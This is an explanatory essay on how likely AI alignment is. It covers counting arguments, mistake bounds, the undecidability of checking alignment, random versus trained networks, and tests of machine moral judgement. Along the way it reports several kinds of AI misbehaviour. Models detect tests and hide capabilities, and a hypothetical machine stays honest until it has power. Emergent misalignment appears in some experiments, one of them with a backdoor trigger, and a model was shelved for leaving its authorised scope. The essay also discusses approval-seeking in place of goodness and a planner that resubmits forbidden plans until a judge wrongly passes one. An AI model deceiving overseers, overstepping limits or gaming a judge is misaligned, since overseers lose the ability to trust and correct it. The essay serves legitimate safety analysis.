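The first three steps of Arvan's argument are hard to deny if the evidence consists only of behaviour. The last step is another counting argument, and no conclusion about probability follows from it without a measure over the functions.

An infinite number of possibilities can share a very small probability. Suppose we give a machine a 90 per cent chance of being honest forever and divide the other 10 per cent among machines that start lying on a particular day, with half going to the first day, a quarter to the second, and so on. Honesty starts out nine times as likely as lying, even though there are infinitely many ways to be a liar and only one way to be honest. After ten honest days, the chance that the machine will ever lie has fallen to about one in 9,200.

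Arvan would need a prior that gives the misaligned functions more weight because there are more of them. He can't give every date on which dishonesty might start the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity, never one. He could give the same probability to every pattern of honest and dishonest days over a fixed period, but the no-free-lunch theorems rest on the same kind of prior, and under it a thousand honest days would be no evidence about the next day.

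Critics usually reply that the same reasoning would defeat all induction. For every future date there is a theory that gravity will stop working on that date. All of these theories fit the evidence so far, but nobody thinks gravity will probably fail. The reply also applies to Arvan's own recommendation, which is to control machines the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. Anyone who expects deterrence to work next year is relying on its past success.

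Arvan answers that learned systems differ from laws of nature. He says that language models can tell when someone is testing them, give the responses they predict will satisfy the experimenters, and sometimes hide what they can do. An emerald can't change its color to suit an observer. Others who find his argument persuasive add that simple explanations have often proved correct in nature, whereas training can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

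This is a much better argument, but it depends on evidence about what training does to models rather than on the number of functions, and such evidence could make misalignment either more or less likely. The remaining part of the original argument is narrower but still worrying. If the 10 per cent goes entirely to machines that will behave honestly until they have real power and then lie, observing honest behaviour before that point leaves the figure at 10 per cent, whether the observation lasts ten days or ten thousand.

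A test is therefore better evidence of honesty the more likely a dishonest machine is to fail it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in recommending that safety claims be treated as conjectures and put to severe tests. If an honest machine would always pass and a dishonest one would pass an ordinary test 99 per cent of the time, ten passes raise the odds of honesty by only about a tenth. If the dishonest machine would pass a severe test only 10 per cent of the time, a single pass multiplies the odds by ten. It is difficult to design a test that a clever dishonest machine would fail, and to know that such a machine would fail it.

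### Counting mistakes instead of functions

Learning theory can analyze prediction without using probabilities. In *online learning*, a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each answer whether it was right. If it always goes with the majority of the hypotheses that still fit, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 hypotheses it makes at most ten mistakes. This kind of guarantee is called a *mistake bound*. The *Littlestone dimension* of a set of hypotheses, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone, is the smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee for that set, in whatever order the questions come.

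Arvan's dated functions are easy by this standard. An observer who expects honesty each day until the machine lies, and expects lies after that, will make at most one mistake, even though the family of functions is infinite. But the bound doesn't show when that mistake will come or how much damage it will do.

In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) use mistake bounds to ask whether anyone can predict how badly a language model will respond to a harmful request. They treat the model as an online learner that writes its response piece by piece, and count a mistake whenever it departs from the safest response it could give. The Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses would give the best bound on its mistakes. But Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, if a widely used conjecture about computation is true,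 no fast method can estimate this dimension to within a constant factor for every set.

Spelda and Stritecky also conclude that alignment can be unpredictable, but for a different reason from Arvan's. They assume that the model has learned to give safe responses, and that the obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation it requires. They think the same obstacle can stop attackers from working out how to make the model fail in a particular way, provided the safe responses stay secret. Developers can meanwhile keep testing and repairing the model.

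The good news seems doubtful, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works and doesn't have to calculate a mistake bound. Spelda and Stritecky themselves describe automated searches that find such prompts, many of which also work on other models.

Spelda and Stritecky's paper is more useful as an answer to despair about induction. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends methods that learn from the errors of every available way of predicting, because in the long run their average performance gets arbitrarily close to that of the best one. He doesn't try to prove that induction will succeed. Spelda and Stritecky argue that learning from a system's errors in this way is the only sound course when people can't predict the system in advance. This is a good policy only when people can recover from the mistakes.

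### Can anyone check the machine itself?

A machine also differs from an emerald in that its makers have its complete program. Reading a short program that always answers "wait" is enough to establish that it has no hidden plan for next January. So even if behaviour can't distinguish an honest machine from a patient liar, inspecting the program might.

No inspection method can determine, for every AI, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, even assuming that someone has already written a judge, a program that determines whether any given output is acceptable. The result follows from *Rice's theorem*, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The proof uses the same method as Turing's proof about the halting problem, constructing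 an AI that misbehaves if the checker approves it.

For systems that always stop, the question is decidable but not necessarily easy. A *feed-forward network* passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce an answer, so a checker can in principle try every input. A network that reads black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels has about 10^120 possible inputs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking a feed-forward network for a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard, and that the question is undecidable for systems able to run any program. He also cites a 2025 result by Yao that checking certain safety requirements is *coNP-complete*. In such problems, a counterexample is quick to verify once found, but there is probably no quick way to confirm that none exists.

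Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't mean that every system is hard to check. They also don't show how many systems are misaligned.

Allowing a few errors sometimes makes checking far easier. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) denies this, claiming that under general conditions any impossibility proof for perfect safety carries over to systems with a small permitted error. But if the error is the share of failures among cases of a known kind, there is a counterexample, since 461 random tests can certify a failure rate of 1 per cent without any inspection of the program. Random tests lose that guarantee if nobody knows which cases will come up, or if an attacker chooses them. Großmann adds that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will still fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

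Melo and colleagues conclude from their proof that engineers should build machines to be checkable instead of trying to check whatever training produces. Engineers can start with parts proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They can also put the judge between the network and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes one that the judge is known to accept. This works for any network that always stops, even if nobody understands it. For an agent that acts in a loop and might run forever, Melo and colleagues propose a limit on the number of steps, like a timer on Passamonti's drone.

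The hospital robot's judge would have to recognise the forbidden action in each of the 1,000 situations and have a permissible alternative ready. A robot with a judge that good would need hardly anything else to be ethical. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, requires less than certainty. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that calculates how likely the AI system is to violate the specification. Großmann objects that the guarantee holds only if the model and the specification are right, and that an accurate model is hard to get in an open and changing environment.

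Computer chips show what verification can do when the specification isn't in dispute. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors that sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, at a cost of $475 million. Testing could not rule out every such fault, because there are about 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers. Intel turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design does what its specification requires. Its engineers could rely on an agreed definition of division. A hospital could use the same method to prove that its robot never enters an operating theatre while a sensor indicates that someone is inside, but somebody would have to define harm before the hospital could prove that the robot never harms a patient.

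## What do trained neural networks show?

Harm has no agreed definition like the one Intel had for division, so AI developers train a network on examples and find out afterwards how it behaves. Whether this is much better than generating networks at random is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tested a version of it, asking whether a network whose weights were redrawn at random until they fit the training examples would behave like one trained in the usual way.

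Functions that fit the examples and fail on everything else vastly outnumber the good ones, as in Belrose and Pope's addition experiment. If every function were equally likely, a random draw would probably land on a bad one, but drawing weights at random makes some functions more likely than others.

### Drawing weights at random

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two procedures. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then labelled another 100. There are 2^100 ways to label those 100 images, or about 10^30, and a network this large could produce any of them while getting every training image right. The researchers trained the network a million times from different starting weights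 and counted how often each set of labels came up. They also estimated how often each set would come up if weights were drawn at random and only those that fit the training images were kept.

Random weights and gradient descent gave nearly the same results. Of the 10^30 possible sets of labels, the same few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The average error on the new images was 1.61 per cent with random weights and 1.88 per cent with gradient descent. Agreement was similar for pictures of clothing, for film reviews and for several variants of gradient descent.

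Only about one set of labels in 10^25 contains three errors or fewer, so finding one blindly would take about 83 bits of selection. If random weights do as well as gradient descent, the main source of those bits must be the training images together with the network's *architecture* (the arrangement of its units and layers), rather than gradient descent. Adding a component designed to help with images made the best set of labels more probable under both methods.

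Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than drawing random networks, and they tested only small tasks with two possible answers. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, did draw random networks. They repeatedly drew the weights of a small image-recognition network, which had more than 10,000 of them, uniformly from between −1 and 1 until the network sorted all its training images correctly. With two kinds of image and between 2 and 32 training examples, the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. The training examples alone didn't force this outcome, since the same network with different weights can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong, as Chiang and colleagues point out in slides for a talk on the work.

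The usual explanation is that more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complex one, because a simple function leaves many weights free to vary, just as a 20-bit rule left 80 bits of a program free. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that nearly all networks with random weights compute simple functions, which generalise as long as they fit the training data. They could reproduce Chiang's result with a different formula for scoring errors, but not with an architecture built to have no bias toward simple functions.

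Guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each image correctly, independently of the others, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion guesses on average, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. A real network's answers aren't independent, so the true numbers may be much lower, but Chiang and colleagues warn that the work can grow exponentially with the number of examples and classes.

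### Is training just a faster way of guessing?

The *volume hypothesis* is the claim that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space than those that don't. If it is true, gradient descent need not be especially good at finding networks that generalise. Later work has given it mixed support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein in which guessed networks did worse than trained ones. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang's result to how the starting weights were chosen and how errors were scaled. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics and found that typical random networks that fit the data often do as well as highly tuned trained ones.

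Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues had used many more. To cover the range between, Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights, which allows about 10^22,866 networks, far too many to sample directly. They instead used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to levels of accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must be pushed away from each level gives a rough estimate of how many networks have that accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

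The table gives their results for the basic network on handwritten digits, with ten classes instead of two.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% correct | 58.7% correct | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% correct | 83.2% correct | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% correct | 88.5% correct | 13.5 |

Random labelling would score 10 per cent, so even the random networks that fit only 30 images score well above chance. Gradient descent still scores higher than random networks at every training-set size. The gap generally shrinks as the data grows, although in a few comparisons it widened slightly between 300 and 600 images. Three sizes are too few to show whether it would ever close. Gradient descent therefore seems to have a useful bias of its own, which matters most when examples are scarce.

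The theory is also unsettled. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simplified kind of network, guessing generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. But Pakman and colleagues mostly found that random networks did slightly better when wider.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for weights drawn evenly from all those that fit the training data, assuming that a smaller network could also explain the data. The large network can reproduce the small one with an enormous number of weight settings, because many of the leftover weights can vary without much effect. With enough examples, these settings far outnumber the ones that fit by accident. The number of examples required grows with the product of the widths and depths of the two networks. If the large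 network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and the small one is 10 wide and 3 deep, that product is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights.

The theorem omits constants and logarithms that could make the real number much larger. A weaker guarantee holds even when some of the training labels are wrong, as some human moral judgments surely are. But the theorem assumes that some small network gives the right verdicts, which a particularist would deny, so the proof can't settle how compact ethics is.

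### What counts as simple for a network

Even if a problem has a short description, networks might not be able to learn it. A commenter on *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum post about neural networks, compares two problems. In one, the learner sees strings of ones and zeros, and the answer depends only on whether a few fixed positions contain an odd number of ones. Networks are very bad at this problem, at least when a few of the answers contain errors. In the other, the learner has to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Networks learned to do this, although scientists had looked for regularities in protein folding for decades with little success.

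Yet the first problem has a short description. If three positions matter in a string of 1,000, there are about 166 million possible sets of positions, and naming the right set takes about 27 bits. But a guess with two of the three positions right does no better than a coin toss, so near misses don't help in finding the right set.

Ethics is probably easier to learn than this, because knowing that an act breaks a promise is already some evidence that the act is wrong. But the commenter is right that nobody has a definition of simplicity that predicts what networks will and won't learn. Without one, the claim that networks prefer simple functions gives little assurance about what they will learn. The commenter writes that if a model caused a catastrophe, people could only conclude that seeking power had been simpler after all.

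### The odds of drawing a language model

Chiang's guessed networks were minute compared with a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the odds for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, which is itself very small. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and move away in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by more than a small fixed amount.
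2. Repeat this in many directions, and use the distances to calculate the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost identically.
3. Weight that volume by the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights, which gives the probability of landing in the region before any training.

The probability was about one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. It corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection, or 39 bits per weight.

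The real odds may be somewhat better. The region extends much further in a few directions than in most others, and random sampling tends to miss those directions, so the simplest form of the method gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this by favouring directions in which changes seem to affect the model little, but they don't know how accurate the corrected figure is. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, and rounding it to that precision hardly affects what a model does. A figure of 39 bits per weight therefore suggests either that the estimated volume is still too small or that training has moved many weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces.

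The estimate also covers only one region, and other regions might contain equally good models. For example, rearranging the units in a layer produces a model that behaves identically. But a layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 arrangements, which takes only 2,568 off an exponent of 360 million. Nobody knows how many models behave differently from Pythia but predict text just as well. There would have to be an enormous number of them to make blind drawing practical.

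Scherlis and Belrose also measured deliberately overfitted networks like those Goldstein and colleagues made. These occupied smaller regions than the good networks, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis. But Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training amounts to a fair draw from the weights that fit the training data, is probably false.

A random draw that fits the data can thus generalise well, but a random draw of a large network will never fit the data. Gradient descent can find a network that does, because it can improve on near misses. Comparing training to random generation means ignoring this difference of about a billion bits.

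None of these experiments tests ethics. In digit sorting, each image has one right answer, and a network that generalises well gives that answer. But a network trained on examples of good conduct could learn either to be honest or to say what its trainers like to hear, and both rules might be simple.

### How much selection is left after pretraining?

Developers of language models do most of the search once, when they train a network to predict text. The pretrained model then acts as a prior over behaviour, which greatly changes the odds of finding a particular behaviour.

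A *token* is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible 50-token replies. Suppose that 10^100 of them would be acceptable answers to some question. Selecting an acceptable one from random strings would then take about 448 bits. But if one in 16 of a pretrained model's replies is acceptable, selecting one takes only four bits, and someone who can recognise an acceptable reply needs 16 attempts on average.

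One in 16 is an assumption, and the rate must vary a lot, because a sound answer to a hard dilemma may be harder to get than an acceptable response to a greeting. Where answers are easy to check, researchers have measured much higher rates. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) report that a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 58.8 per cent of a set of school maths problems before they adapted it. That rate leaves less than one bit of selection per answer. The model had already had some training in following instructions.

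Picking out good replies is also different from getting a model to give them unaided. At four bits each, a thousand replies need 4,000 bits, unless a single change to the model improves them all, as one rule did for the hospital robot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates how large that change has to be. The hypothesis is roughly that a model gains nearly all its abilities in pretraining, so later training only has to bring them out. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and measures it for programs that can call on a pretrained model. This is conditional description length, with the model as the input.

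Programs of a few kilobytes (a kilobyte is about 8,000 bits) were enough to adapt pretrained models to perform strongly at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Versions of the models saved after pretraining alone could also be adapted to perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Further training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. So pretraining can leave millions of bits to find, even if that is a small fraction of the billion or more that a blind draw would need.

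Gan and Isola cite an even smaller adaptation, in which Morris and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 of its parameters. At 32 bits each, those parameters hold 416 bits, almost exactly the number the hospital robot needed. The match is a coincidence, and the 13 parameters are useless without the rest of the model.

### Guessing again, from a better place

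Gan and Isola then tried random guessing again, this time starting from pretrained weights. They added a small random change to all of a model's weights and tested the altered model on a task. After doing this thousands of times, they kept the 50 best versions and had them vote on each answer. The 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the maths problems rose from 58.8 to 76.4 per cent. Across most of the tasks and models they tried, the method matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. Keeping 50 versions out of 5,000 amounts to less than 7 bits of selection per version kept.

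How well this procedure works depends heavily on the network it starts from. On a number puzzle, it scored close to zero with networks that had no pretraining, whatever their size, and it didn't improve a very small pretrained model either. Helpful changes become more common as pretrained models grow. Gan and Isola describe small models as a haystack with a needle in it, and large pretrained ones as surrounded by a thicket of solutions.

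Some of the improvement was superficial. In a test with a 3-billion-weight model, the voting versions answered 86.7 per cent of the maths problems correctly. Of that score, 19 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Voting also accounts for much of the gain, and it improves the standard methods too.

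Another of their findings matters more for ethics. Changes that improved the model at one task tended to make it worse at others. Gan and Isola tested maths, programming, chemistry and story-writing, but not conduct. If the same is true of honesty, someone who picks random changes for their effect on maths could end up with a less honest model, and would find out only by testing for honesty too.

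### A small push in the wrong direction

A small amount of training may also make a model behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave people harmful advice. The original model gave no such answers.

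Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The deception, or at least the lack of an innocent reason, seems to matter. In another version of the experiment, a model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. It then gave misaligned answers on other subjects, but only when the trigger was present. Tests without the trigger wouldn't have revealed the problem, and this is the kind of failure that worries Arvan.

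Follow-up studies found the effect in other settings. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights. The researchers also produced it by adding one very small component, without changing the original weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported finding patterns of activity inside the models that strongly influence this behaviour. They also restored good conduct by training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples.

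Good and bad conduct therefore seem to lie close together in these models, since a short course of training can move a model from either one to the other. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training mostly affects which of them it imitates. That would also fit Brown and Ventura's observation that a good legal code and its exact reverse are about equally complex, since a model that can represent one needs only a few more bits to represent the other.

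At least two hypotheses fitted the 6,000 examples: "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". By the size principle, a child who heard about 6,000 misdeeds, all of them in programming, would have good reason to favour the narrower one. But a model trained this way learns which answers to give, not which questions to expect, so the absence of questions about other subjects is no evidence against the broader hypothesis. The choice between the two then depends on the model's inductive bias, which in GPT-4o partly favoured the broader one.

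Training on insecure code affected more than code because a model's behaviours are connected. Encouragingly, these connections also mean that a modest number of good examples can improve behaviour that no example covers, though a few bad examples can do damage where nobody thinks to look. If the behaviours were unrelated, like separate rows in a table, insecure code would have spoiled only the behaviour related to code, but good examples would have taught the model nothing about new situations.

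The experiments also show that a model can need only a few bits of selection per reply and still be unsafe to use. Even on the selected questions, the spoiled GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, so it needed only a third of a bit per answer, far less than the four bits in the earlier example. But no hospital would want a model that gives unacceptable answers one time in five.

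### A thousand steps without a fault

The number of bits per reply becomes more misleading when a model works as an *agent*, carrying out a long task by itself. It may take hundreds of steps between the instruction and the result, such as reading files, running programs, sending messages and spending money. If each step is acceptable with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps are acceptable is *a*^*n*.

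| Acceptable steps | Faultless runs of 100 steps | Faultless runs of 1,000 steps | Faultless runs of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 2 × 10^−44 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that acts acceptably in 99.9 per cent of its steps completes a 1,000-step task without a fault only 37 per cent of the time. Multiplying probabilities also made faultless behaviour rare for the hospital robot, but this agent needs only 1.4 bits of selection, compared with 415 for the robot.

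Somebody could supply those 1.4 bits for a draft or a simulation by running the agent about three times and keeping the faultless run. This doesn't work if the agent is sending real messages and deleting real files, because a bad run does its damage before anyone can reject it.

Real steps aren't independent, so the same average rate of bad steps can give very different results. If all the bad steps fell in one run out of every thousand, 99.9 per cent of runs would be faultless. Clustering is worse when the faults fall in the situations where an agent's limits matter. This can happen when an agent finds its permitted route blocked and tries one forbidden route after another.

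Requiring a run to have no faults is also a strict standard. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time commits one fault per 1,000-step run on average, and about 98 per cent of its runs contain three or fewer. A company could tolerate that if the faults were clumsy sentences in an email, but not if one of them might be a breach of another company's computers.

Developers have run into this problem with their most capable models. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The episode is no evidence that training resembles random generation, since a randomly generated network couldn't have taken on a task at all. But a model that stays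 within its limits at nearly every step can still fail to do so reliably over a long task.

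## If a system can tell right from wrong, is the search over?

A language model that oversteps its limits during a long task may still be able to explain why an agent should stay within them. People can also know what is right without doing it. A con artist has to understand what his victims care about, and he may advise a friend to return a lost wallet but keep any he finds himself.

Knowing, judging and being guided are three different tasks, and a system can do some without the others. *Knowing* means containing a good model of what people value, *judging* means giving good moral verdicts when asked, and *being guided* means acting on those verdicts. A system could know without judging, because it might lie or say nothing.

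Each task needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can look for moral knowledge inside a model. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by reading moral reasoning from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between question and answer. Moral judgment is easier to test, since researchers can ask questions and mark the answers. Evidence about whether morality guides a system has to come largely from its conduct, and a deceptive system can behave well until the stakes are high.

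### A textbook of 1.7 million verdicts

Delphi was an early large test of whether a machine can make moral judgements. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had 11 billion weights and extra training in common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, some of them automatic rewordings of others. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks.

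Delphi could adjust its answers to small changes in a situation. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its answers matched people's judgements on 92.8 per cent of the examples the researchers held back from training. The figure was 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, the best of the general models they tested without first showing them examples.

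Delphi scored 86.9 per cent when trained on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, or about 1,700, and 93.2 per cent on the same measure when trained on the full set. A thousand times as many examples roughly halved the errors. Much of what Delphi needed was probably in the model before its moral training began.

Some of the remaining errors were strange or ugly. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements that some group of people has some human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, and about 6 per cent of those that concerned groups defined by wealth or class. When they reworded the statements to say that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2 per cent, so part of the trouble was that its answers described the world as it is. It also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there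 find it offensive, and it could go wrong on odd questions that most people would find easy, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

### Marking the reasoning

A system can reach a good verdict for bad reasons, so *MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for the answers, such as considering a particular person's interests. A language model checks whether the reasoning meets each criterion. On average, fourteen models from 2025 satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. Models that were better at mathematics or programming weren't noticeably better at moral reasoning.

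These scores look worse than they are. When *MoReBench* asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, they averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, because nobody fits every relevant point into that length.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the test underestimates the models. Zhu and Lazar asked language models to write criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had done. Lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored around 70. Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria that it found too specific, and had another model review the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

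The first result is good evidence that models can recognise moral considerations. The second is harder to interpret because looser criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, a model with 4 billion weights scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Perhaps small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones, but it seems at least as likely that the revised test is now too easy to distinguish them.

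Zhu and Lazar accept that their results cover structured dilemmas and don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Such details are common on a hospital ward. Still, anyone can now use a machine that lists what matters in a dilemma and discusses it sensibly.

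### Have language models specified human values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked what this implies for older arguments about alignment. He was challenging arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He read its researchers as saying that it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and then hard to get an AI to pursue outcomes that score well.

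Barnett thought language models had made the specification much easier. He recalled a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, since the broom's goal left out everything else Mickey cared about. But GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to show such a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as the function that MIRI had found hard to write. His standard for those answers was the judgement of an average person.

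He concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably think alignment is somewhat easier than they did before. He didn't say the specification problem was completely solved, and he wrote that he was "not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value".

Many readers misread Barnett as saying that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values. Yudkowsky rejected that reading of MIRI in his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and said the essay was about "the algorithmic complexity of human values". He didn't name anyone, but Barnett replied that he had never read MIRI that way either. Barnett's post now opens with the warning "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values."

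In the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky allowed that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes "could possibly simplify some particular approaches to alignment", though he thought those approaches would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal. Barnett agreed that the essay's narrow point was not wrong. He has since said that his post was careless and that he should have made it harder to misread.

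Barnett seems right about the history. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good", and that reads like a worry about specification. But the other worry is also old. Sotala had already argued that a machine could understand its makers' wishes without being guided by them. Barnett and Yudkowsky both accept that a capable AI will know what people value and that knowing isn't enough. They still disagree about how much a good judge of right and wrong helps with the rest.

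### Pointing at what is already there

If a model already represents human values, its makers only have to identify that representation, not write the values out. Suppose human values would take 10 million bits to describe from scratch, and a model contains a million concepts that could serve as its goal. Specifying one of those concepts takes about 20 bits, which is tiny even compared with the information that, in practice, still has to be found after pretraining.

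People at MIRI had considered a similar idea. Barnett quotes an article from Arbital, a website that explained alignment problems. The article says that a function that works out human values from evidence is plausibly much simpler than the values themselves. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a function.

The wrong concepts, though, take no more bits to specify than the right one. Any model that represents people accurately will have separate concepts for what is good for them, what they say they want and what an evaluator will approve of. In the toy model each takes 20 bits, and training has to select the right one using labels from evaluators.

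Suppose trainers label 10,000 answers as good or bad and get 100 wrong, all by approving confident answers that hide a mistake. The concept "what evaluators approve of" predicts every label, while "what is good" predicts 9,900 and leaves the other 100 to be explained as random errors. If a Bayesian learner expects random errors at a rate of 1 per cent under either concept, the labels favour approval by about 663 bits, some 33 times the number needed to name either concept. Another 10,000 labels with the same rate and kind of error would double that advantage.

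Random slips wouldn't have this effect, because knowing what evaluators usually approve of doesn't help to predict a slip. The trainers could also correct their labels. If they corrected 50 of the 100, the two concepts would fit the labels equally well, and if they corrected more, goodness would fit better. But these are the cases that fooled them, so they would need some other way to find the right labels, such as checking months later whether a treatment had worked, and even a few corrections may be hard to make.

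Gradient descent need not behave like a Bayesian learner, so it might still produce a model that pursues goodness. Asking the trained model moral questions would be a poor way to check, because a model that pursues approval will also condemn flattery when asked about it, since evaluators approve of that answer.

### A judge under pressure

The makers could instead keep the judge separate and have it screen what another system proposes. This can work well when the other system isn't trying to get around it. Jiang and colleagues had Delphi choose among sentences proposed by a story-writing model. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1 to 30.5 per cent higher on kindness, fairness and similar qualities than the strongest alternatives, with no loss in writing quality.

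Suppose a planner can achieve its goal best with a forbidden plan. It submits one version after another until the judge approves one. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a forbidden plan gets through depends on the number of attempts as follows.

| Forbidden plans the judge wrongly passes | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
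| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The monkey's arithmetic applies here too, but the target is now a mistake by the judge. Random generation is good enough to find a mistake by a judge that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, even though it is hopeless for finding a faultless robot. A planner that learned from its rejections would find one faster.

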